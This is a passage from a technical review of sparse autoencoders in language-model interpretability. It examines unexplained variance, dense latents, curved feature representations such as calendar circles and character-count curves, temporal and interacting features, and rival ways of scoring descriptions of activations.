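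An error of that size is plausible. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometric Wall* that the wider SAEs in this collection had different training budgets from the narrower ones, so the curve mixes the effects of width and training. Gao and colleagues' work on GPT-4 has a similar problem. Their separate curve for the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute levels off at 0.09, about half the constant in their joint formula, though both curves should reach the same limit with unlimited compute.

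Zaher and colleagues fitted scaling curves to all 844 released SAEs for the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, which isn't enough to fit a floor, so they could fit one at only six layers. They also found that the exponent varies a lot with depth, so a curve from one layer doesn't describe a whole network.

The amount left unexplained also depends on which variance is counted. As the earlier example showed, FVU can be low even when errors outside a dominant direction are large. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% unexplained outside the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Across the models tested, this figure ranged from 12% to 33%. These SAEs were small and saw only five million tokens of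 text, so larger SAEs trained on more text might leave less unexplained. For SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, a newer public collection, the FVU outside the first principal component was about 2.1 times the total FVU. Gao and colleagues scaled each activation to unit length, which should reduce the problem in their curves.

### A model with three kinds of error

To explain their results, Engels and colleagues add a dense term D(x) to the sparse sum:

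$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i + D(x)$$

D(x) stands for whatever has no sparse code and doesn't fit into a low-dimensional subspace, such as noise or features that aren't directions. Suppose an SAE with n latents has learned rough versions $\hat f_i$ of the n most common features, with coefficients $\hat a_i$. Its error is then

$$e = \sum_{i>n} a_i f_i \;+\; D(x) \;+\; \sum_{i\le n}\left(a_i f_i - \hat a_i \hat f_i\right)$$

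The first sum contains the features the SAE hasn't learned, and the last term contains the error it introduces. Wider dictionaries shrink the first sum but may do little to reduce the other two terms.

The model would explain why a linear regression can predict the squared length of an error. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular features, where each feature has a unit direction $f_i$ and is either off or on with a fixed strength $s_i$. The squared length of the sum is then the total of $s_i^2$ over the active features. The inner product of the sum with $v = \sum_i s_i f_i$ is the same total, so the prediction is exact. For example, if two features have strengths 3 and 4, then $v = 3f_1 + 4f_2$, and the inner product is 9 when only the first is active, 16 when only the second is, and 25 when both are.

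If feature strengths vary, the prediction is only approximate. For coefficients that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation between predicted and actual squared length is $3/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.90. (Engels and colleagues give 0.73, which seems to be an arithmetic mistake.) Overlap between directions also makes the prediction less accurate, though not by much if features are nearly perpendicular and few are active together. On this view, the lengths of the SAE's errors are predictable because the errors consist largely of features that the SAE hasn't learned.

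However, passing this test is weak evidence for sparsity. The on-or-off example works equally well if every feature fires half of the time. Passing requires asymmetry. If x and −x are equally common, as in Gaussian data with mean zero, the best linear prediction of the squared length has an R² of zero, because x and −x have the same length but opposite inner products with v. Sparse features whose coefficients have random signs would also fail for this reason.

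Engels and colleagues applied the test to different parts of the activations for 329 SAEs. A linear regression predicted the squared length of the activations almost perfectly. It did notably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error, and they take this as a sign that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. They also trained new SAEs on each part of one SAE's error. The FVU was 0.59 for the nonlinear part and 0.54 for the linear part, and the latents from the linear part were about five percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are consistent with their interpretation, but they are small. The new SAE also explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so that part still contains structure an SAE can learn.

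### Adding known amounts of noise

Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense term, while the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear error. They checked this on data where they controlled all three sources of error. They used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, since these are sums of known directions with realistic codes, and passed them through the same SAE again. They switched off some latents to imitate unlearned features, added noise to the artificial activations to imitate the dense term, and added noise to the SAE's output to imitate the error it introduces.

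| Added noise | Correlation with estimated dense term | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| In the activations | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| In the SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

So the method separated the two kinds of noise well, but it failed on a second artificial dataset, made of sums of about 100 active features out of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Some of the features were hidden, and the rest were treated as the reconstruction. With no noise present, the reconstruction and the linear error together should have explained all the variance. Instead, as more features were hidden, the explained variance fell and then rose again, with its lowest point in the middle of the range.

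A short calculation gives this shape. Suppose the hidden features carry a share q of the variance, and both hidden and visible features are spread evenly over all dimensions. The best linear guess for the hidden part is then simply qx. This leaves a share

$$(1-q)^2 q + q^2(1-q) = q(1-q)$$

of the total variance unexplained. The result is zero when nothing or everything is hidden, and it peaks at a quarter when half is hidden. A linear map can't do better because the hidden and visible features occupy the same dimensions.

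A large or partly predictable nonlinear error does not by itself show whether activations are sparse sums of features. If features overlap heavily, as superposition implies, unlearned features contribute to the nonlinear error even when every activation is an exact sparse sum. With a total FVU of 0.31, the formula gives a linear error of 0.10 and a nonlinear error of 0.21. Isotropic Gaussian data would produce the same split if the SAE projected each sample onto its active latents.

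The measured split between linear and nonlinear error doesn't match the formula exactly. For the SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the two errors were about equal. The formula also predicts that the nonlinear error falls from 0.21 to 0.17 between 16,000 and one million latents, but Engels and colleagues found it roughly constant at this layer. The unexplained variance in real activations therefore seems to be concentrated in certain directions. Unlearned features could cause this, but so could uneven variance, because reconstructing directions in which activations hardly vary does little to reduce an SAE's loss. Repeating the regressions on Gaussian data with the same covariance would help distinguish these explanations.

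### Rare features

Some of the missing variance surely comes from features too rare for the SAE to learn. In the toy data of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs found mainly the most frequent features when firing rates were unequal. Real text presumably also has a long tail of rare topics and names.

If dictionaries leave variance unexplained because they miss rare features, training on a narrower range of text should reduce it, because some of those features become common. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that, on Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error than general-purpose SAEs, and less of that error was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that the general-purpose SAEs had missed clinical features, but a single domain is also less varied and so easier to reconstruct with a given number of latents.

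Rare features explain the falling part of the curve better than they explain the floor. If the i-th most important feature contributes variance in proportion to $i^{-1.317}$, an SAE that learns the top n features leaves out a share proportional to $n^{-0.317}$, which matches the falling part of the Gemma curve without any constant. For rare features to produce an apparent floor as well, there would have to be a second, much longer tail of features whose total contribution hardly falls over the range of sizes tested. Such a tail is possible, but nothing in the scaling data distinguishes it from noise.

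### Dense signals

The activations also contain signals that aren't sparse. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found the same latents among those that fired most often in various SAEs for GPT-2 small. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and another on about 35%, more strongly near the beginning. A third was tied to the first position, and a fourth fired on repetitive text such as lists of dates.

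Dense latents could be a side effect of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and picked out the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The results were the same for two dictionary sizes, and they suggest that dense latents reflect something in the activations.

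Many of these latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues suspected that such pairs were a failure of optimization. Sun and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that each pair represents a single line. SAE coefficients can't be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two latents.

Some dense latents track the position in a sentence, paragraph or passage, and others respond to the part of speech or promote tokens that start with a certain letter. Another group points in directions that hardly affect the scores of individual tokens. Removing one of these directions clearly changed how spread out the next-token probabilities were, but freezing the network's normalization step made this change much smaller. The network therefore appears to use this direction to adjust its confidence.

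These results contradict a strict version of the sparse linear model in which every feature is rare. They are weaker evidence about the floor on unexplained variance, because SAEs learn dense latents, and the signals those latents carry are therefore mostly in the reconstruction, not the reconstruction error. An SAE can also represent a signal along one line easily, since it takes up only one active latent per position. The dense term in Engels and colleagues' model has to be spread over many dimensions, and nobody has yet identified such a signal in the reconstruction error. The useful dense signals found so far only make its existence more plausible.

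### Fitting error and curved features

Some of the unexplained variance must come from SAEs that fit badly. To test the encoder, Engels and colleagues kept each dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that chose as many latents as the SAE had used. This lowered the total FVU by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so the encoder doesn't seem to be the main problem.

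A poor dictionary could still be causing some of the unexplained variance. On synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a better encoder brought no meaningful improvement when the learned directions were wrong, so we would expect only a small gain from gradient pursuit if the dictionary were poor too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that some error is avoidable. Removing the first principal component before training, and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards, lowered the error in the other directions by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B with the same number of active latents. In the other models, the improvement was only 0.8% to 4.9%. One dense direction can therefore waste a lot of an SAE's capacity, but it accounted for little of the error in most of these models.

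If a feature traces a curve or a curved surface instead of a line, a finite set of directions can only approximate it. Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 256 to 4,096 and 32 active latents on 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space. Curvature was the best predictor of the error remaining at the largest width, and the SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. However, the surfaces themselves had at most 16 dimensions, so 32 active latents were always enough to cover a flat one. The experiment therefore shows that curvature can leave error, but it doesn't rule out that dense flat signals can too.

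A floor on unexplained variance could be fitted at six Gemma layers, three in each of two models. Within each model, layers with more strongly curved activations had higher floors, a match that would occur by chance in both models one time in 36. Curvature and dimension also rose together at these layers, so the results don't show which one matters. The paper doesn't claim that the floor would persist with unlimited width, and it need not persist for a curved feature, since a large enough dictionary can place latents all along the curve.

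These explanations are compatible. The unexplained variance that falls as dictionaries grow seems to come from features that only larger dictionaries learn. The part that seems constant could come from noise, dense signals, a poorly fitted dictionary or curvature. If it comes mostly from poor fitting, the sparse linear model would remain viable.

### Loss after substitution

The missing variance might not matter if the network ignored it. To find out, researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the network predicts the next token. They often report the result as *loss recovered*:

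$$1 - \frac{\ell_{\mathrm{SAE}} - \ell_{\mathrm{original}}}{\ell_{\mathrm{zero}} - \ell_{\mathrm{original}}}$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.5, and the loss with a zero vector is 12. The SAE then recovers 95% of the loss. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure, because setting a whole residual-stream activation to zero practically destroys the network's performance.

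A more demanding measure converts the loss into the amount of compute needed to train a similar network to the same loss. Gao and colleagues did this for their SAE with 16 million latents. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. This damage came from one SAE at one layer. Explaining a computation that runs through several layers would require several SAEs, and their errors could add up.

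Expressing the damage as lost compute can make it sound worse than it is, because loss improves slowly with compute. For example, if the reducible part of a model's loss falls as the −0.05 power of compute, losing 90% of the compute raises that part by only 12%. A 90% loss of compute also doesn't mean that the SAE missed 90% of the features. Few papers report the conversion, and it is hard to work out without the original loss, the baseline and a scaling curve for the network.

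When SAE reconstructions replace the original activations, some of the increase in the language model's loss may also arise because later layers process slightly unusual inputs poorly. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explores adapting the language model after SAE training. Any loss recovered by adapting the model probably wasn't caused by information missing from the reconstruction.

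Engels and colleagues measured how much the linear and nonlinear parts of the SAE error each add to the network's loss. When they added either part back to the reconstruction, the extra loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. So the nonlinear error also affects the network's output. This agrees with the corrected comparison by Lee and Heimersheim, in which SAE errors were about as harmful as typical differences between activations.

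### When variance and effect come apart

Individual directions can have effects out of proportion to their variance, even if effects are proportional on average. In GPT-2 small, activations at the first token position are more than ten times as long as others in most layers. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs reconstructed these activations especially well relative to their length, but substituting the reconstructions raised the loss more there than at other positions. The long component at this position seems to matter mainly because later tokens attend to it.

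Shi and colleagues describe a study by Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the network's output after the first position. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the output used two.

Another way to measure how much the unexplained part matters is to trace how influence passes through the network. Shi and colleagues report that Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this for an 18-layer language model, using 10 million latents that imitate the network's computation. Error terms supplied whatever the latents missed, and 39% of the weighted paths from input to output ran through at least one error term. This isn't comparable with an FVU of 39%, because longer paths have more chances to include an error term.

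The largest reported gap between variance and effect comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic report. It introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in activation space. The direction shows how, averaged over many texts, a small change to the activation would affect the network's tendency to produce that token now or later. The report calls the set of sparse non-negative sums of these directions *J-space*.

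In one experiment, the vector for a concept was computed by taking Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The vector's J-space component, an approximation using 16 Jacobian-lens directions, contained a median of only 6% to 7% of its variance.

To compare the component with the rest of the vector, they prompted the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. While it did so, they swapped the vector for its choice with the vector for another item. The test counted as a success if the new item was among the five most likely answers.

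| What they exchanged | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The Jacobian-lens directions of the two items | 88% |
| The J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

When later layers were also prevented from rebuilding the J-space component, the success rate for the rest fell to zero. A small share of the variance can therefore account for nearly all of the effect on a particular behaviour.

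The comparison favours J-space in two ways. The researchers chose its directions for their effect on what the model says, and then tested what the model says. They also scaled all changes to the same length. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so the scaling made that component nearly four times as large relative to the rest. The experiment therefore compares the two parts' effects per unit of length, not their effects at natural size. The other 93% is useful too, since the model could still parse text and write fluently with its J-space suppressed.

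J-space components also make up no more than 10% of the variance of whole activations at any layer, so these directions are far from a complete sparse description. An SAE error of 20% could include all of the J-space component or none of it. As Shi and colleagues note, the report compares J-space with the directions of SAE latents but doesn't test whether SAE reconstructions preserve an activation's J-space component. Without that test, an SAE with an FVU of 0.2 could have lost very little or a great deal of what the model uses for this kind of task.

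## Structure that independent sparse features do not predict

Even if an SAE reconstructed every activation perfectly, its directions and codes might be organized in ways the sparse linear model doesn't predict. In the simplest version of the model, directions overlap only because there isn't room for all of them to be perpendicular, so it doesn't matter which features end up close together. This version also assumes that features fire independently of each other and of earlier positions in the text, and that their contributions add. Researchers have reported exceptions to all of these assumptions. Some only require a different distribution over codes, while others suggest that single directions are the wrong units.

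### Days of the week on a circle

If each day of the week has its own direction, the simple model doesn't predict any particular order among the seven directions. But *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported that the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order in GPT-2 small. The days and months also formed such circles in Mistral 7B, a larger language model. The team grouped SAE latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their main axes of variation. The first axis usually reflected how strongly the group fired, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

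The calendar order is unlikely to be due to chance. Seven days placed at random on a circle would fall in calendar order, in either direction, one time in 360, and twelve months would do so about one time in 20 million.

Spanning a plane doesn't make a group of latents a single two-dimensional feature. Latitude and longitude could fill a plane while varying independently, and then they would just be two features. Breeds of dog could also span several dimensions, with only one breed present at a time. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b in one of these two ways. Either a and b are independent, or the distribution is a mixture in which some of the points have b = 0 and lie apart from the others. Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so they measure how close a feature f comes to each:

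$$I_{\min} = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\varepsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

$I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. $M_\varepsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit into one narrow band, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1. An irreducible feature has a high $I_{\min}$ and a low $M_\varepsilon$. For points spread evenly around a circle, at any rotation, knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. No band contains more than about 22% of these points. If two one-dimensional features fired equally often but never together, one band would contain at least half of the points.

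Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, a score combining both measures ranked the days 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the measures ranked the months 105th. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features. The other high-scoring groups may have meanings nobody has recognized, or such features may be rare.

### Whether networks compute with the circle

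A circle in a plot could be a by-product that the network doesn't use. To test this, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as by guessing, so a network can have the circles without being able to use them for this task.

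In the two larger models, they fitted a linear map from the five main axes of variation to a circle of days. They then moved an activation's position on that circle to another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

The fitted map alone is weak evidence for calendar order. Seven averages vary in only six dimensions, so a map from five dimensions could fit up to about five sixths of the variance of a circle even if the days were in scrambled order. A plane found by grouping SAE latents leaves much less freedom in the fit, and it worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the average difference between the scores of the old and new answers to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the five-axis method. When the layer-8 fits were used at layer 6,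 the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the five-axis fit had no effect. Moving activations to points inside and outside the circle showed that the angle mostly determined the answer. In another test, activations for "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than those for "very late on Monday".

These results contradict the assumption of one direction per feature, but not the sum itself. A point at angle θ on a circle of radius 1 is

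$$\cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; v$$

for two perpendicular directions u and v. SAE coefficients can't be negative, so a dictionary needs four latents (u, −u, v and −v), of which at most two are active. The circle is therefore an exact sparse sum, but its two coefficients depend on each other, since their squares always add up to 1. Engels and colleagues accept this point and describe their circles as linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Their proposed replacement for the simple model is a sparse sum of low-dimensional features.

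### A curve for counting characters

Like days and months, numbers can have curved representations. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives only tokens.

The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and describing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this does not show that the count has a single direction. If the curve were a helix, for example, height alone could give the count exactly even if most of the variance were in the turns.

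Removing these six dimensions changed the model's predictions substantially only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the position on the curve with the position for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

The extra dimensions are useful for computation. Placing 150 counts along a straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours, whereas a curve can separate them while keeping the vectors similar in length. The model also has to compare the count with the line width. Some attention heads do this by rotating one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which isn't possible with a one-dimensional representation. The rotation raises the cosine similarity between matching points from at most about 0.25 to close to 1.

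*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) applies the same analysis to Llama-3.1-8B and uses a helix-like curve as a target to improve the model's line breaking. The model's curve matched this target most closely, with an R² of 0.93, after fine-tuning that directly rewarded the shape, so the original model's curve is less regular.

### How latents cover a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that together describe the counting curve quite well. Each fires over a range of counts, with two or three active at a time. Mixing neighbouring latents in changing proportions closely reproduces the 150 averages, apart from slight kinks near the latents' own directions. The approximation claim therefore holds here, but the dictionary does not contain the curve itself, and no single latent represents the count.

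Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve or curved surface:

| Way of covering it | Which latents fire | Typical co-firing |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group everywhere, spanning the subspace that contains the curve | Latents fire together |
| Shattering | Nearly separate sets for different stretches of the curve | Latents exclude each other |
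| Dilution | Many overlapping sets, with no small group that is enough | A mixture of both |

They trained SAEs of five types on Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. To reconstruct one curve, these SAEs needed many more latents than the curve's subspace has dimensions, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, some latents fired on a particular last digit, while others responded to the decade.

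This matters for the recovery claim because many sets of latents can cover a circle equally well, so SAEs trained from different random seeds may learn different ones. That, rather than poor optimization, could explain some of the disagreement between seeds that Nelson and colleagues measured.

It also matters for the search that found the circles of days and months. Latents that cover distant parts of one curve needn't have similar directions, so grouping them by cosine similarity can miss the connection. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted an *Ising model*, which describes how latents switch on and off together. With $s_j = 1$ if latent j is active and −1 if not, the log-odds that latent i is active, given the state of all the others, are

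$$2\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j\Big)$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires. A positive $J_{ij}$ means that two latents tend to fire together, after accounting for all the others, and a negative one means that they tend not to. These couplings clearly separated the latents for colours, days and temperatures, whereas the cosine similarities did not, but the comparison used only three latents per group. The method also found a set of latents related to measurement error in scientific text, which nobody had been looking for.

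### Whether ordered directions contradict superposition

In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel argues that the circles reveal a gap in the theory even if SAEs reconstruct them perfectly. Suppose someone who fully understands an activation space in terms of superposition describes it to another person by listing the features, explaining when each one fires, and adding that any nearly perpendicular set of directions will do. The other person could build a space with the same features firing on the same texts, but the days of the week would probably be out of order. A network that uses the angle between days could not use this copy. Sending the whole decoder matrix would fix the copy, but that large table of numbers would not explain the space.

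He also points out that maps of SAE directions show clusters of related features, which random placement would not produce. He suspects circles are only the easiest structure to notice, because they fit in a plane and researchers had already seen them in networks trained on modular addition. Explaining these structures could require a separate account of each shape, an additional theory of how features are arranged, or a new theory that replaces superposition.

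To illustrate the last option, Mendel imagines a space in which the distance between two sentences reflects how much they differ in meaning. Sentences about blue things and sentences about boats would form clusters, and an SAE might find a direction for each. But the clusters would result from how the space is organized, and the space would not be built from them. In this report's terms, the approximation claim would be true but the generation claim would be false.

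The strength of the argument depends on what superposition is supposed to predict. Shi and colleagues define superposition as requiring only that feature directions overlap and that a decoder can recover the features. Months arranged in a circle meet this definition, but it doesn't predict the circle. Mendel argues against a stronger view, in which all overlap is an unwanted side effect of limited space, so the details of the arrangement carry no information.

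Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer a reply: correlated one-dimensional features can form a circle by themselves when a network has to squeeze them into few dimensions. Suppose twelve features are correlated in a cycle, so that each occurs most often with its neighbours. Their covariance then depends only on the distance around the cycle, and the main axes of variation of such data are waves. Apart from the overall level, the slowest waves carry the most variance. A network that keeps only these two assigns feature i the direction

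$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{12}\right)$$

which puts the twelve features on a circle in order.

Overlap is useful in this arrangement. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together and have similar directions, the presence of one increases the reading for the other, and that higher reading is usually correct. This arrangement also needs smaller weights than keeping the features apart and filtering out the interference, so training that penalizes large weights favours it.

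Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders with a ReLU on twelve such features. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks used the circular arrangement. With six to ten, they placed features in opposite pairs, and with twelve, they made all the features perpendicular to each other. Prieto and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions to reconstruct which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, with words like "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with.

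The reply shows that ordered directions don't require a two-dimensional feature as their cause. It also fits GPT-2, which has the circles but can't do the calendar tasks. But it doesn't cover everything, because correlations between words in a passage don't carry over directly to SAE latents that fire on single tokens. On the token "Monday", for example, usually only one day is present. A circle could also arise from correlations and later become useful, which would be consistent with the interventions in Mistral. To explain ordered structure without correlations, Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that mark the presence of something from features that carry a value. The character count seems to be the second kind.

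### Codes that depend on earlier text

An SAE processes each position separately, although a topic or a speaker can persist for hundreds of tokens. The independence assumption that Lubana and colleagues identified follows from the form of the loss. The sparsity penalty is a sum over positions, and if one reads it as a negative log-probability, the sum becomes a product:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto e^{-\lambda \sum_t S(z_t)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda S(z_t)}$$

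Because the factors are identical, the expected sparsity is the same at every position. This prior describes the codes before the SAE processes any data. The codes the SAE produces can still be correlated, because similar activations get similar codes. The assumption therefore matters most when sampling artificial text from the model, or if it makes training produce a worse dictionary.

Lubana and colleagues checked these assumptions against activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The similarity between an activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier changed with position in the text. The subspace spanned by the previous 500 activations contained up to 80% of an activation's variance. For comparison, 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would contain 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly, and more if they favoured the directions in which activations vary most. The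 fairest baseline is 500 activations from other texts.

They also report that activations become denser as context accumulates. Their measure takes activations at the same position in different texts, scales them to unit length, and computes

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{E[(x \cdot x')^2]}$$

where x and x′ come from two different texts. This effective number of dimensions increased steadily with position but stayed almost constant after they shuffled the positions within each text.

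The result shows that texts become less alike, but not that each activation contains more features. Suppose every activation has exactly one active feature, drawn from 10 perpendicular ones early in the text and from 1,000 later. Then $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ rises from 10 to 1,000 while L0 stays at 1. Reconstruction error that grows with position at a fixed L0 would be more direct evidence that later activations contain more features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark noted that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, which hints at this.

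If activations become denser than the SAE's limit allows, the codes will be unstable. When the activations near a point vary in more dimensions than there are active latents, no fixed set of active latents can reconstruct them all. An accurate SAE must then use different latents for almost identical activations.

The proposed remedy, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, splits each activation into a predictable part and a new part. An attention layer computes the code of the predictable part as a weighted average of codes from earlier positions, with no limit on the number of active latents. An ordinary sparse code represents the new part. Only the sparse code is assumed to be independent over time.

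On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE, and the two were also nearly equal on stories and computer code. Access to earlier positions therefore improved the fit little or not at all, but it had advantages in what the predictable codes represent. They grouped tokens from the same event in a story, separated users from assistants in dialogues, and followed much smoother paths through a conversation, scoring about 2 on a measure of how winding a path is, compared with 25 to 30 for SAE codes. But averaging over earlier positions almost guarantees smoothness, so a running average of ordinary SAE codes would be a useful control. At a deeper layer of Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be better suited to such layers.

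### Features that interact

The sparse linear model also assumes that the contribution of one feature doesn't depend on which others are present. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tested this at one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. He trained an SAE with 50,000 latents and then predicted its error from its own code z, using a linear term and a term for pairs of latents. The pair term starts from

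$$\sum_{i<j} (v_i \circ v_j)\, z_i z_j$$

where each latent has a learned vector $v_i$ of 300 numbers and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. It can represent, for example, that "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis".

Together, the two terms lowered the reconstruction error by 23%, but the linear term accounted for about 95% of the correction. A linear term doesn't test additivity. If it uses the same code as the decoder, it only changes the dictionary, since

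$$W_{dec}\,z + Wz = (W_{dec} + W)\,z$$

Its large contribution may therefore mean that the original SAE fitted poorly, which is plausible after only five million tokens of training.

Training all the parts together lowered the error by 41% relative to the SAE. It also brought the network's predictions closer to the original ones when the reconstruction replaced the activation:

| Part added | Reduction in KL divergence | Reduction in next-token loss |
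|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 50.9% | 25.7% |
| Pair term | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Both | 51.9% | 26.2% |

The pair term has some effect by itself but adds at most one percentage point to the linear term. Claflin acknowledges this overlap and suggests that most of the structure may be low-order.

He also looked for an interaction between formal and emotional language. Changing one component of the pair term affected the scores of related words in a way that formality and emotion didn't explain separately (p = 0.027). He had chosen this component from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to the test sentences, so the result needs replication. Later layers are also nonlinear, so they could create an interaction in the output even if the activation were a plain sum. However, changing the linear term produced no such interaction.

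A larger dictionary could also account for many interactions by adding a latent for each important combination, like the latent for "red circle" in Smith's example. The activations would again be sparse sums, but of combinations instead of their parts.

### Features stored by size

Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single vector as memory, provide a more extreme exception. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained such networks to memorize and repeat a sequence of tokens. Networks with 48 or 64 dimensions distinguished the positions in the sequence by magnitude instead of direction. The researchers call these *onion* representations because the tokens lie in layers of different size, and any direction crosses several layers.

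Decimal numbers work similarly. In 0.37, both digits lie on the same number line. One can recover them by reading off the larger part, 0.3, and subtracting it, but no linear function of the number separates them. An SAE trained on such numbers could reconstruct all of them perfectly with one latent, but its coefficient would mix the two digits, so the dictionary would reveal nothing about the stored features.

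Networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 dimensions learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although Csordás and colleagues found that these networks were also compatible with onion-based mechanisms. The onion solution therefore appeared alone only in networks with fewer dimensions, which were trained on a toy task and were not transformers. This result disproves the claim that networks must give each feature its own direction, but it is not evidence that language models store much information in onion representations.

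### Richer codes or different units

Whether an exception threatens the dictionary depends on whether the same directions could produce the observed activations with a better distribution over codes.

| Exception | Would a richer distribution over codes be enough? |
|---|---|
| Dependence between positions | Yes: the equation applies to each position separately |
| Sparsity that changes with context | Yes, by letting the number of active features vary |
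| Separate day or month features in calendar order | For their co-firing, yes; their arrangement also needs an explanation, such as compression of correlated features |
| Character counts and other continuous values | Only with tight constraints on the coefficients; a curve is the simpler unit |
| Interactions between features | No, unless the dictionary adds latents for combinations |
| Onion representations | No: several features share the same directions |

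Curves are the hardest case to classify, because a dictionary with enough latents can approximate any of them. An Ising model could make neighbouring latents fire together, but it doesn't determine how strongly each one fires. Sampling the strengths of two neighbouring latents independently would produce artificial activations that fill the wedge between their directions, whereas the real ones stay close to a thin curve. A code distribution that also reproduced the strengths would have to contain the shape of the curve. It then makes more sense to treat the curve as the feature, or to use units larger than a line, such as blocks of directions or local subspaces.

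## Rival descriptions of the same activations

Every model of activations fails some predictive check given enough data, so a misfit means little without knowing how badly the alternatives fit. An SAE that leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained might still be the best description available, or a model without sparse features might do better. Finding out requires scoring the candidates on a common scale.

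### Held-out likelihood and description length

*Held-out likelihood* can score any model that assigns a probability density p(x) to activations. The score is the average of log₂ p(x) over activations that were not used to fit the model. Training activations are unsuitable because a flexible model can score arbitrarily high on them, for example by putting a very narrow peak on each one. Only differences between models' scores matter, since rescaling the activations shifts all scores equally. A model that scores 1 higher than another gives a typical new activation twice the density.

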